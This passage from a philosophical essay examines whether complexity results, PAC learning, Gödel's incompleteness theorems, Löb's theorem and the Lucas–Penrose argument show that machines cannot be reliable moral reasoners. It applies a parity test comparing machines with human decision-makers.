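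The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning gives a more encouraging result. A learner chooses from a set of H possible rules, and it wants an error rate of at most ε, with a probability of at most δ that it ends up with a worse rule. It is enough to find a rule that fits n examples, where

n = (1/ε) × ln(H/δ).

Suppose a machine has to choose among a million possible rules for deciding which patients need urgent care. It needs about 1,840 examples to have a 99% chance of choosing a rule that makes mistakes in at most 1% of cases, and about 18,400 to have the same chance of choosing one that makes mistakes in at most 0.1%.

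Unlike the impossibility results, this one uses an error rate as its standard, and it shows that a machine can meet that standard if one of the possible rules is completely correct, the examples have correct labels, and new cases come from the same source as the examples. A program trained on one hospital's patients has no such guarantee at another. Even with enough examples, finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard for some kinds of rule, but the theory doesn't rule out a low error rate in general.

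### Which results depend on P ≠ NP

P versus NP is still open, and the results about Bayesian networks, the do-no-harm principle and the best Nash equilibrium would not survive a proof that P = NP. Each problem would then have a polynomial-time method (or, for Bayesian networks, at least one for estimating the probabilities). That method might still be too slow to use, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless even for ten actions.

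The PSPACE results are a little more secure because they assume only that P and PSPACE differ, which might be true even if P = NP. Some of the learning results instead assume that certain codes are hard to break.

Several results need no unproved assumption, including the number of questions in c4, the no-free-lunch theorems, and the undecidability of planning with no limit on the number of steps. Reasoning in some logics also takes exponential time whatever the answer to P versus NP, including one that describes what everyone in a group knows, what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Premise 2 of Stenseke's argument is therefore well supported. The weak point is the critic's extra premise that an agent has to be perfect to be reliable.

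### People run out of time too

The standard in this argument is getting the right answer in every case before the deadline. People fail it at least as badly as computers do. If each of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain could rate a thousand plans per second, the brain would still need about 450 years to rate every combination of 80 actions.

The problem would remain even if the mind were not a computer. The rescue leader in c4 can't know that she has found the best plan until she has asked about all of them. An experienced leader may have a good sense of which plans are worth asking about, which makes her likely to find a good plan but doesn't guarantee that she finds the best one.

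Cognitive scientists use the same limits to study how people think. Iris van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, argues that a theory of what the mind computes is plausible only if a mind with realistic resources could perform that computation. She thinks allowing only problems solvable in polynomial time would be too strict. People may also manage problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with some part of the input, as long as that part stays small.

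Stenseke applies this to ethics. His Moral Tractability Thesis is that human moral thinking and behaviour are also limited to what is tractable. He suggests using the thesis to revise moral theories that give people impossible instructions, and to judge when a bad decision is blameworthy. A leader who overlooks the best of 15 plans may have been careless, but it would be unreasonable to blame her just for overlooking the best of a billion in an hour. Stenseke admits that these conclusions about people rest on speculative assumptions, since nobody thinks people make moral decisions by going through every possible plan.

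*The Moral First Aid Manual* (1986), a lecture by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes what people do when they don't have time to solve a moral problem fully. He imagines a philosophy department that has to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student and receives 250,000 applications. Reading them all properly would leave no time for teaching and use up the prize money. So the department eliminates most candidates by a few crude criteria, holds a lottery to reduce the rest to a manageable number, and reads only those applications carefully. It will probably never find out whether it eliminated the best candidate.

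Dennett thinks moral decisions are generally like this, because there are always more considerations than anyone has time for. People need ways to stop deliberating. Thoughts such as "But I promised" or "That would be murder" work well, but only if people are a little dogmatic about them. Someone who always asked whether this promise was really worth keeping would start deliberating again.

Some rescue leaders and committees are still reliable enough to trust, so the critic's extra premise fails the parity test. A computer can compare a billion plans in the time a person takes to compare one or two, but this is an advantage only if its estimates of the plans are good. If it picks the highest of a billion rough estimates, it will probably pick a plan it has overestimated.

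### A criterion of rightness or a way of deciding

Utilitarians have long answered the complaint that nobody has time to calculate all the consequences. In *Act-Utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) distinguishes an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. The theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences could be true even if it gave nobody a usable method for finding that act. Similarly, the best chess move is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play, but nobody would advise a player with five minutes left to work out every continuation.

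John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Sailors go to sea with an almanac already calculated, so they don't wait to work out the positions of the stars. Mill thought people likewise had moral rules based on the whole past experience of humanity.

This answer works equally well for machines. If a utilitarian doctor may follow rules of thumb, so may a utilitarian program, and neither has to solve c4 before treating a patient. The test for both is whether their rules lead to good results, which observers can investigate.

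Stenseke and Balkenius tested a simple version of Mill's almanac in a simulation. Their programs faced ten kinds of situation, each with several possible actions worth between −40 and +40, and made 300 decisions. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. A second kept using the first action it found with a positive value, which was much faster but gave worse outcomes. A third also tried every action, but then saved the best one as a rule. It reached the same optimal values as the first program with a twentieth of the computation.

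The simulation left out the danger of learning by trial and error. A program can safely try every action only if none is disastrous, and a real medical program can't try every action on patients. The simulated situations also recurred in exactly the same form, so a saved rule never went out of date.

When a good rule leads to a bad result, a utilitarian still has to say that the act was wrong, even if the agent, human or machine, was sensible to follow the rule. Stenseke points out that this makes it difficult to tell incompetence from wrongdoing. He also warns against "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that a rule must be good because it has lasted. Perhaps nobody has compared the rule with the alternatives.

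Deciding when to stop following a rule and think again also takes time. Organizations deal with this by giving staff simple rules and telling them which cases to refer to someone senior. Programmers can do the same for a machine.

### Approximate answers

When the best answer takes too long to find, an obvious reply is to accept one that is nearly as good. Suppose the rescue leader must divide the survivors between two large shelters and wants to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. This problem, called Max-Cut, is NP-hard. Tossing a coin for each survivor separates half of the feuding pairs on average. A polynomial-time method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995 does much better, separating on average at least 87.8% of the largest number possible. If the best division separates 90 pairs, their method separates at least 79 on average.

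If P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more than this on every input. Subhash Khot and colleagues showed in the 2000s that doing so is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture was open until October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written proof and a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies similar limits for many other optimization problems.

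For some problems, even guaranteeing a small fraction of the best possible result is intractable. With restless bandits, it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether the best policy achieves any reward at all. A method that always achieved at least 1% of the best possible reward would answer that question, because it would achieve some reward whenever the best policy did. Guaranteeing 1% is therefore PSPACE-hard too.

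Stenseke also cautions that a guarantee may be too weak to be morally acceptable. An approximation could have a value of 50 when the best solution has a value of 100, and somebody would have to decide whether that is close enough. He leaves the question open because the answer could vary greatly from case to case. This reservation is fair, but it applies to people too. No surgeon gets the best possible result for every patient, so a hospital has to decide how good a surgeon's results must be.

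The guarantee is also only a minimum. A method guaranteed to achieve at least half the best possible value may usually achieve nearly all of it, and only tests on realistic cases can show whether it does.

Closeness to the best outcome is also different from an error rate. A program that always chooses a plan 99% as good as the best one is wrong every time if only the best plan is right, yet most people would gladly have it run their ambulance service. Another program might find the best plan in 99% of cases and choose a catastrophic one in the rest. Comparing these programs requires considering how bad their mistakes are as well as how often they occur.

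### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and many real cases are much easier, most simply because they are small. A leader with four possible actions can compare all 64 ordered plans by hand, even though the general problem is intractable.

Structure can help just as much. Suppose only five of 30 possible actions affect each other, and the other 25 each do the same amount of good or harm whatever else happens. The leader can rate the 31 combinations of the five, then rate each of the other 25 separately. She still finds the best unordered plan, with 56 ratings instead of more than a billion. Van Rooij has this kind of case in mind, because the difficulty grows exponentially only with the number of actions that interact.

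Assuming such a structure is risky if the world doesn't have it. If shutting off the gas also disables the pump that keeps the basement dry, a leader who treats the shutoff as an independent action may flood the basement and drown someone. Stenseke makes this point about Bayesian networks. They are fast to use when each variable depends on only a few others, but networks limited in this way may misrepresent what causes what. People make the same trade-off whenever they ignore side effects to keep a decision manageable.

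Kidney exchange is a real moral problem whose structure makes it easier to solve. Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. Two or three of these patient-donor pairs can often solve this by exchanging donors, and the organizers want to arrange as many transplants as possible. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007), in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, proved that finding the best set of exchanges is NP-hard when each exchange can include up to three pairs. But their program found the best set for simulated pools of 10,000 pairs.

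Some pools would surely take the program too long to solve. The organizers could then stop it at a deadline and use the best set of exchanges it had found. They would also have to decide what "best" means, since the set with the most transplants may leave out patients who are unusually hard to match, and the program can't determine whether that is fair.

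## Gödel's theorems and the completeness of moral theories

Programmers could try to give a machine a moral theory for deciding questions such as whether a set of kidney exchanges is fair. According to incompleteness arguments, any such theory will leave some moral questions unanswered.

The philosopher Elad Uzan argues this way in *The incompleteness of ethics*, an essay in the magazine Aeon that (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* quotes at length. Uzan compares ethics with physics. Newton's laws of motion are a few compact postulates with wide-ranging consequences, and a utilitarian similarly starts from the principle that people should maximize overall wellbeing and works out what it implies. Uzan thinks AI is well suited to applying a given theory to new and complicated cases, but that it doesn't generate new moral principles. With Gödel's theorem added, the argument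 has five steps:

1. An ethical theory consists of basic principles and whatever follows from them.
2. A machine that reasons morally derives its verdicts from the principles of such a theory, so its moral reasoning is a formal system.
3. Any consistent formal system that can describe arithmetic is incomplete.
4. So there are moral truths that no machine can prove.
5. So people will always have to decide what is right.

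Aeon's *Philosophy* page sums up the last step as "deciding what is right will always be our burden".

Step 4 wouldn't follow even if every moral theory contained arithmetic. Gödel's theorem shows that each system has its own unprovable sentence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any sentence that one system can't prove is provable in another, such as one that has it as an axiom. So although every machine of this kind misses some truth, there may be no truth that they all miss.

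Uzan could make the weaker claim that each machine misses at least one moral truth. This claim depends on whether moral theories meet the conditions of Gödel's theorem, and whether the sentences they can neither prove nor disprove are about morality.

### Which moral theories meet the conditions

The theorem requires a consistent system, axioms that an algorithm can list, and enough arithmetic of whole numbers.

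Many moral views have no list of axioms. Someone who believes the right act is whatever a wise person would do has to find out what wise people do, and may doubt that anyone could write it all down. Uzan himself suggests that moral judgment draws on intuition, historical awareness and context, which "resist formalisation". If he is right, ethics is not a formal system and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Machines may still have trouble with intuition and context, but that objection would not depend on Gödel's theorem.

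Some researchers have turned a moral theory into a formal system. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes a computer encoding of the theory of Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and wellbeing, and must therefore grant the same right to everyone else who does. Automated theorem provers helped reveal hidden issues in his argument. Step 2 describes this sort of program quite well. Gödel's theorem also applies to it, because higher-order logic contains arithmetic under the usual assumption that there are infinitely many objects. But the arithmetic comes from the logic, not from Gewirth's principle, which is about rights.

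A theory can contain arithmetic without mentioning numbers, as long as one can define, in the theory's own terms, things that behave like whole numbers when added and multiplied. A theory with general rules about statements of any length might qualify, since strings of letters can stand in for numbers. Most moral principles are far too limited to define such things.

Gödel's theorems do not apply to utilitarianism merely because it involves adding, multiplying and comparing amounts of welfare, though this arithmetic makes it seem a better candidate. The amounts are usually real numbers, which include fractions and numbers like √2. In 1948 Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete and decidable, which means an algorithm can answer every question in its language.

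Suppose a drug benefits a patient by b units of welfare per milligram, but its side effects grow with the square of the dose, so x milligrams produce a gain of bx − x². A doctor wants to know whether some dose gives a gain of at least c. The best dose is b/2, which gives b²/4, so the answer is yes exactly when b² ≥ 4c. If b is 6, for example, the largest possible gain is 9. The doctor can therefore answer a question about infinitely many doses by comparing two numbers.

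Tarski's method does this for every question in the language. It removes each "there is" and "for every" in turn, until only comparisons between particular numbers remain. A hospital with 40 patients could use it to find out whether any division of the budget would make all of them better off, if somebody had written their welfare as formulas in the language. Incompleteness would not prevent this, though the calculation might take far too long, in which case the complexity arguments would apply.

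The real numbers include the whole numbers, but the theory of the real numbers is complete and arithmetic is not. This is because Tarski's language cannot express "x is a whole number". The equation x² + y² = 3, for example, has infinitely many solutions in real numbers and none in whole numbers, and the theory covers only questions about the real solutions. A moral theory that ranks populations of every possible size may well need to refer to whole numbers of people in general, and if it also involves multiplying those numbers, Gödel's theorem applies.

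Consistency is also harder to achieve than it sounds. In standard logic, an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including both that torture is wrong and that it isn't, so it is complete but useless. Turning an ordinary person's moral beliefs into axioms without first removing the contradictions might produce such a system.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

Suppose a hospital has a triage code that divides patients into four groups and ranks the groups, with a lottery within each group. The code settles every question about who should be treated first. The hospital then adds the axioms of arithmetic so that its machine can also calculate doses. By Gödel's theorem, the combined system is incomplete, but it still settles every question about who should be treated first.

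The sentence that Gödel's proof constructs is about numbers, and adding a moral theory to the system doesn't make that sentence a moral one. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Gödel's Theorem* raises the same objection to claims that the theorem sets profound limits on science. He writes that it shows, at most, that some propositions about numbers have no formal proof. The theorem also covers only deduction from axioms, which he thinks is far from our only source of knowledge.

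### A promise that depends on arithmetic

A defender of Uzan can do better by making a duty depend on a sentence about numbers. The simplest way is a promise.

Goodstein's theorem says that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0. Such a sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written in powers of 3, then changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it, and so on. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, and this sequence takes more than 10 to the power of 100 million steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem in 1944, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it can't be proved in Peano arithmetic,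 the standard set of axioms for whole numbers.

Suppose Maya promises to give Tom £100 if and only if every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and has no other reason to pay him. A machine reasons from Peano arithmetic and the rule that people must keep their promises. It can prove that Maya must pay if and only if every sequence reaches 0. It can't prove that she must pay, because it could then prove Goodstein's theorem, which can't be proved from Peano arithmetic. It also can't prove that she needn't pay, unless Peano arithmetic proves something false. Its theory therefore doesn't settle whether Maya must pay, even though she must, because Goodstein's theorem is true.

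A mathematician who knows Goodstein's proof can tell Maya this. The mathematician does better than the machine here because she uses stronger axioms, and the machine's designers can give it the same ones.

However strong a system's axioms are, some promises will create obligations that it can't prove. Work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, completed in 1970, implies that for every system of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, some equations have no whole-number solution but the system can't prove this. This assumes that the system never proves that an equation has a solution when it doesn't. Let E be one of these equations, and suppose Maya promises to pay Tom if and only if E has no whole-number solution. She owes him the money, but the system can't prove that she does.

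Maya has the same problem. Without further mathematical grounds, she can only try one set of numbers after another, and she can never show that she has to pay just by failing to find a solution. But she may have further grounds, because mathematicians can, for instance, construct E so that it has a solution only if the system contradicts itself. If Maya trusts the system, she should then conclude that E has no solution and pay. As with the guard who trusted ZF, a machine with one extra axiom would reach the same conclusion.

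Some promises that depend on mathematical claims might not create a definite duty. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Logicians disagree about whether to adopt an axiom that would settle it, and perhaps it is neither true nor false. If Maya had promised to pay Tom if and only if the hypothesis is true, there might be no fact about whether she owes him anything. In that case, a machine that couldn't determine whether she owes him would not be missing a moral truth.

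The promise to pay if E has no solution shows that Gödel's theorem can apply to moral questions, which critics sometimes don't concede. But the difficulty is entirely mathematical, and small children understand the moral principle involved. It would also have been sensible for Tom to ask for a deadline and an agreement about what happens if nobody has settled the question by then.

### Gaps and conflicts that need no theorem

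Moral codes are incomplete in much more familiar ways. A code may give no guidance about which of two equally sick patients gets the last ventilator. Codes also contain rules that conflict. For example, someone who passes an accident on the way to a promised meeting with a friend can't both keep the promise and stay to help.

Moral dilemmas are traditionally seen as a symptom of an inconsistent moral code. In *On Incompleteness, Inconsistency and Moral Dilemmas*, Glendinning (2014) adds that an incomplete code produces them too, so consistency can't fully protect against them. He then uses Gödel's theorems to argue that the wish to be rid of both inconsistency and incompleteness is futile.

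The last step has the same weakness as Uzan's argument, because a code about ventilators and promises need not contain arithmetic. Even when it does, the gaps people worry about differ from those in Gödel's theorem. Any complete theory becomes incomplete if it loses an axiom it needs, and restoring the axiom makes it complete again. If the triage code lost its lottery rule, it would not cover equally sick patients, and the hospital could fix this by restoring the rule or adopting another. Gödel's theorem is about systems that stay incomplete no matter which axioms we add, as long as an algorithm can list the added axioms and the system stays consistent.

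Maya's problem also isn't a dilemma in the usual sense, because one of her options is right and she can't tell which. Someone who has to choose between saving a friend and saving a stranger may know all the relevant facts and still feel that she will wrong somebody whatever she does, and no progress in mathematics would help her.

Glendinning's argument is about moral codes, whoever follows them, so if it worked, it would count against a judge who reasons from principles as much as against a machine that does. It therefore fails the parity test for the weaker version of step 4. Its standard requires a reliable agent's moral theory to settle every moral question, and no judge has such a theory. When a statute doesn't cover a case, she still has to rule on it, and people can trust her to do so sensibly without believing that the law already contained the answer.

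### Whether an agent can trust its own reasoning

Gödel's second theorem raises a different worry. If a machine's principles are consistent and include enough arithmetic, the machine can't use them to prove their consistency. One might wonder why anyone should rely on principles that could turn out to contradict each other.

But a theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't be worth much, because, as Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an inconsistent theory can prove everything, including its own consistency. The second theorem mattered to mathematicians because it ruled out David Hilbert's plan to prove strong theories consistent by using much weaker ones that nobody doubted. A strong theory can prove whatever the weaker ones can, so if it can't prove its own consistency, neither can they.

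There is very little doubt left that the triage code is consistent. Its designers can show that the priority rules add no contradiction to arithmetic by describing one possible ward in which all the rules hold. They can't rule out that arithmetic itself is inconsistent, but a hospital that took this possibility seriously would also have to distrust its pharmacists' calculations. Consistency is also a very low moral standard, since a code that required everyone to be as cruel as possible could meet it.

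A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 bears more directly on self-trust. A machine's designers might want it to prove, for any sentence A, "If I can prove A, then A is true." A could be "It is safe to give this patient penicillin." Löb showed that a system of the relevant kind can prove this about A only if it can already prove A.

Schwarz's textbook introduces the proof with a trick that seems to establish that Santa Claus exists. The trick uses the sentence S, "Santa Claus exists if S is true." Suppose S is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that Santa Claus exists if S is true, which is just what S states. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

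Something has clearly gone wrong, and the usual diagnosis is that sentences can't talk about their own truth so freely. Löb's proof avoids the problem by using "provable" instead of "true". Suppose a system F can prove "if F proves A, then A". The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence S that F proves to be equivalent to "if F proves S, then A". F can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose F proves S. Then F also proves the equivalent sentence, "if F proves S, then A".
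2. F can check its own proof of S, so it proves that F proves S. Together with step 1, this means that F proves A.
3. By the assumption about F and A, it follows that A.
4. So if F proves S, then A. This is equivalent to S, so F has now proved S.
5. F can check that proof as well. With step 4, it follows that A.

The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When A is "0 = 1", the statement "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that F is consistent, so F can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

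Gödel's theorems don't prevent a machine from using its proofs. If it proves from true premises that penicillin is safe for a patient, it can recommend penicillin without first proving that its proofs are reliable in general. The limit matters more when an agent has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. Suppose a medical program is about to hand over its patients to a new version with the same axioms, and its designers want the old version to prove beforehand that any treatment the new one proves safe really will be safe. By Löb's theorem, the old version can prove this about a particular treatment only if its own axioms already prove that treatment safe. It may still be able to prove something narrower, such as that the new version will never exceed a dose limit.

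People who relied only on proof would have the same trouble. Schwarz quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel considered someone who sets up a definite list of axioms and rules, perceives with mathematical certainty that they are all correct, and believes that they contain all of mathematics. This person contradicts himself, because if he perceives that the axioms are correct, he also perceives that they are consistent, which is a mathematical fact he can't derive from them. A judge who made the same two claims about her moral and mathematical principles would make the same mistake.

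Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, discusses the possibility that human reason is a formal system and that we don't know whether it is consistent. People would then be relying on a commitment to consistency rather than a proof of it. Charlesworth would object that real people are neither infallible nor purely formal reasoners, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit them. That seems right, but being exempt from the theorem gives them no extra reason to trust themselves. A person who has changed her mind about moral questions before has good reason to think that some of her present moral beliefs are false too. If she still trusts her judgment, it is presumably because it has served her well so far and because other people tell her when she goes wrong. A machine's users can look for the same sort of evidence.

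### Revising the axioms

Perhaps people escape this limit because they aren't limited to a fixed list of principles. When ventilators first kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, doctors had no settled rule about whether those patients were alive, so they worked out a new one. Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, quotes the philosopher John Lucas, who took Gödel's proof to show that reasoning comes "in all sorts of novel forms". In Lucas's view, we can't anticipate these forms, but we can recognize them as cogent when we see them. Panu Raatikainen similarly told Wolchover that progress on some mathematical problems may require creating new concepts.

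Machines can revise their axioms as well. Schwarz describes how someone who accepts the standard axioms of set theory can add the statement that they are consistent, then the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. A program can do this indefinitely, and can combine the whole infinite series into one system and start again. Each extended system is still incomplete, whether a program or a person picks the new axiom, so revision doesn't give either of them a complete theory.

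If a fixed program makes all the revisions, receives no input from outside and never takes anything back, then an algorithm can list everything the program will ever accept. Gödel's theorem applies to that list, provided the list is consistent and includes its own logical consequences. But a program that learns from experience or from arguments with people receives input from outside, just as a person does.

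Being able to retract an answer also helps. A very simple program could answer questions about equations like E by assuming that there is no solution, searching for one anyway, and changing its answer if it finds one. It would eventually have the right answer for every equation, and it would change each answer at most once. However, it would never prove that an answer of "no solution" is final. Maya could likewise pay Tom now and ask for her £100 back if anybody ever finds a solution.

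Being able to revise principles also doesn't guarantee revising them well. When a system can neither prove nor disprove a sentence, one can add either the sentence or its negation without creating a contradiction, so logic alone doesn't determine which to add. People have sometimes adopted terrible moral principles, and a machine could do the same. Uzan may be right that present AI systems mostly apply principles people have given them. Finding out whether machines could also propose good new ones requires experiments, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on the question.

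### Language models

Step 2 assumes that a machine derives its moral verdicts from fixed axioms. This assumption was natural when researchers expected to program moral theories directly, and it still fits the encoding of Gewirth. It doesn't fit language models, which learn from examples how to continue a text. A developer may give a model written principles, but the model doesn't treat them as axioms and check that each verdict follows from them.

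Like any computer program, a language model is equivalent to a formal system in the sense that a formal system can describe everything the model calculates. But the theorems of that system are statements about the calculation. If the model writes "Lying is always wrong", the system proves that the model writes this sentence for a certain input, not that lying is always wrong.

Suppose instead that we count the model's own statements as its theorems. They will hardly ever be consistent, because models can give conflicting answers to differently worded versions of the same question, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Charlesworth's two assumptions, infallibility and purely formal reasoning, therefore fail for language models as they do for people. A model asked whether Maya owes Tom £100 will probably answer even if no proof is available, and it may be wrong. It could also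 use a theorem prover, whose proofs would be subject to Gödel's limits, and rely on its own judgment when the prover found nothing, much as a judge might after consulting a mathematician.

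## Whether human judgment escapes the limits of computation

The impossibility arguments have so far failed the parity test because people also fail the standards these arguments set for machines. A defender could change this by showing that people can do something no algorithm can. For instance, if the human guard could always tell harmless software from harmful, she would succeed where every robot fails. Lucas and Penrose tried to prove from Gödel's theorem that the human mind surpasses every machine. Others look for the difference in physics, in free will, or in the fact that nobody can write good judgment down as rules.

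### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues that no machine can do everything a mind can do. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. Somebody could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system S, and whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of S.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, since people can.
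3. If S is consistent, there is a sentence G that S can't prove, so the machine can't produce G as true. If S is inconsistent, the machine is no model of a mind.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. So the person can do something the machine can't, and her mind is not that machine.

If a critic adds G to the machine as an axiom, or gives the machine a routine that keeps adding such sentences, the extended machine still has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compares this exchange to a game in which his opponent has to name one particular machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then has to find something that machine can't do.

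Turing had called it a petty triumph to beat one machine on a question that another might answer. Lucas replies that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He accepts that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question it can't answer is "rather niggling", but he needs only one difference to show that they are not the same.

A critic of machine ethics needs more than Lucas's argument. If a doctor can see the truth of a sentence about numbers that the hospital's program can't prove, this doesn't show which of them treats patients better, or that the doctor is always right. Still, if Lucas were correct, some human thinking would be beyond any program, and a defender of his argument could at least hope that moral thinking is too.

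### Knowing that one is consistent

The main objection is to step 4. Gödel's proof shows that G is true if S is consistent, but S can also prove this conditional. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that S is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper appeared. Lucas discusses it in the paper and admits that "there is no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency.

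The logician Stanisław Krajewski gives the example of W. V. Quine's set theory NF in his essay for Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020). When Krajewski wrote the essay, nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Logicians could construct its Gödel sentence by the usual method, but they couldn't see whether it was true.

Lucas answers that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. If his opponent hesitates, Lucas asks whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it wouldn't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, and so its Gödel sentence is true. However, the opponent may not know what the machine would do, and a machine could ask the same question.

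Lucas also has to assume that he is consistent. Lewis, in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, describes him as relying on "certain credible premises about himself". Lucas accepts that people contradict themselves, but he thinks these contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He argues that if people were inconsistent machines, they would be willing to believe anything. However, a contradiction can stay hidden for years without having that effect. Gottlob Frege, for example, missed one in his own system of logic. When Hutton objected that we aren't entitled to assert our own consistency, Lucas (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, replied "Maybe not", though he rejected Hutton's reasons.

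Krajewski proves that anyone who used Lucas's method systematically would be inconsistent. Suppose Lucas has a mechanical procedure that gives, for every consistent machine, a sentence the machine never produces. The procedure may also give sentences for some inconsistent machines, since no algorithm can always tell the two kinds apart. Another machine, K, could then apply the procedure to all machines and list the resulting sentences. If these sentences were consistent with each other, K would be a consistent machine, so the procedure would have to give a sentence for K that K never lists. But K lists every sentence the procedure gives, so the sentences must contradict each other.

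Lucas could avoid this result by saying that his procedure isn't mechanical, but then he would be assuming what he was trying to prove, that people can do something that isn't mechanical.

### Penrose's version

Penrose developed the argument in two books published in 1989 and 1994. He supposes that some algorithm T has exactly the abilities of human mathematicians, and considers three possibilities. People might know T and know that it matches their abilities. They might know T but not know that it matches. Or they might be unable to know T.

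The first possibility leads to a contradiction like the one Gödel described in his 1951 lecture. Mathematicians believe that their methods prove only truths. So if they knew that T matched those methods, they could see that T's Gödel sentence was true, even though T can't prove it. Krajewski thinks this part of the argument is justified.

Penrose considers the other two possibilities very implausible. Mathematicians build their subject from simple, obvious steps, and he thinks an algorithm too obscure for anyone to check "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about". But the algorithm behind a mathematician's thinking might look nothing like the steps she writes in a proof. Krajewski imagines a robot civilization on the Moon that evolves until it produces Luke, a robot with exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Human scientists could have Luke's full program and still be unable to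 tell whether it was consistent. Luke might also use Lucas's argument to try to prove that robots are superior to people.

Penrose also gives an argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect T. Suppose human mathematical reasoning matches T, and people know that their reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then T is sound, and it remains sound if we add the statement that human reasoning matches T, so the enlarged system is consistent. People can work this out, but the enlarged system can't prove it, even though it should be able to prove whatever people can.

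Penrose concludes that human reasoning doesn't match T. The philosopher David Chalmers points out that Penrose's other assumption, that people know their reasoning is sound, leads to a contradiction by itself. Krajewski gives a version of the proof for any reasoner who knows what she has proved, knows what follows from her knowledge, and knows that she knows it. If she can also apply Gödel's construction to her own knowledge, she can't prove that she is consistent without contradicting herself. The proof doesn't assume that she is a machine, so even a mind that no algorithm could match would have this limit.

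### A sentence that Lucas can't assert

In his reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley is known for turning the argument on Lucas himself with a sentence that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy words as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula".

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," he is claiming that he can't consistently do what he is doing. So either he is inconsistent, or the sentence is true and he can't assert it. Whiteley can assert it consistently, but nobody would infer that Whiteley has a more powerful mind than Lucas.

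Lucas could object that Gödel's sentence is about numbers, while Whiteley's is an English sentence about itself, and such sentences can lead to paradox, as the one about Santa Claus did. That is a fair objection to treating Whiteley's sentence as a theorem, but Whiteley's comparison still illustrates a weakness in step 5. An outsider may be able to assert a truth that a particular reasoner can't, simply because the truth is about that reasoner.

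### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In his 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or no human proof could settle whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that one machine could produce all the mathematics that people could ever prove, and that none of it is false. By Gödel's theorem, some equation has no whole-number solution but the machine can't prove this, so people can't either. Therefore, if people could eventually determine whether each equation has a whole-number solution, no machine could match them.

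Both halves of the disjunction may be true. Gödel rejected the second half because, as Barcsák reports, he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it couldn't answer. This expresses faith in reason, and Gödel didn't present it as a theorem. He later told the philosopher Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and "even be empirically discoverable", though nobody could prove that it was equivalent.

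The disjunction gives the defender little help. If its second half is true, there are questions that people can never answer. If only the first half is true, human mathematicians with unlimited time and memory could outdo every machine. The philosopher Peter Koellner doubts that this idealization makes sense, since no real person could carry out a calculation with more steps than there are particles in the universe. In his view, the claim that "the mind can be mechanized" is either too indefinite to be true or false, or about as good an example of an absolutely undecidable statement as one might find.

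It would also be hard to find evidence that a particular person surpasses all machines. Boyer pointed out in 1983 that everybody says and writes only a finite amount in a lifetime, so a program could in principle contain all of it. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person could still do. That may be right, but nobody can observe everything a person could do.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

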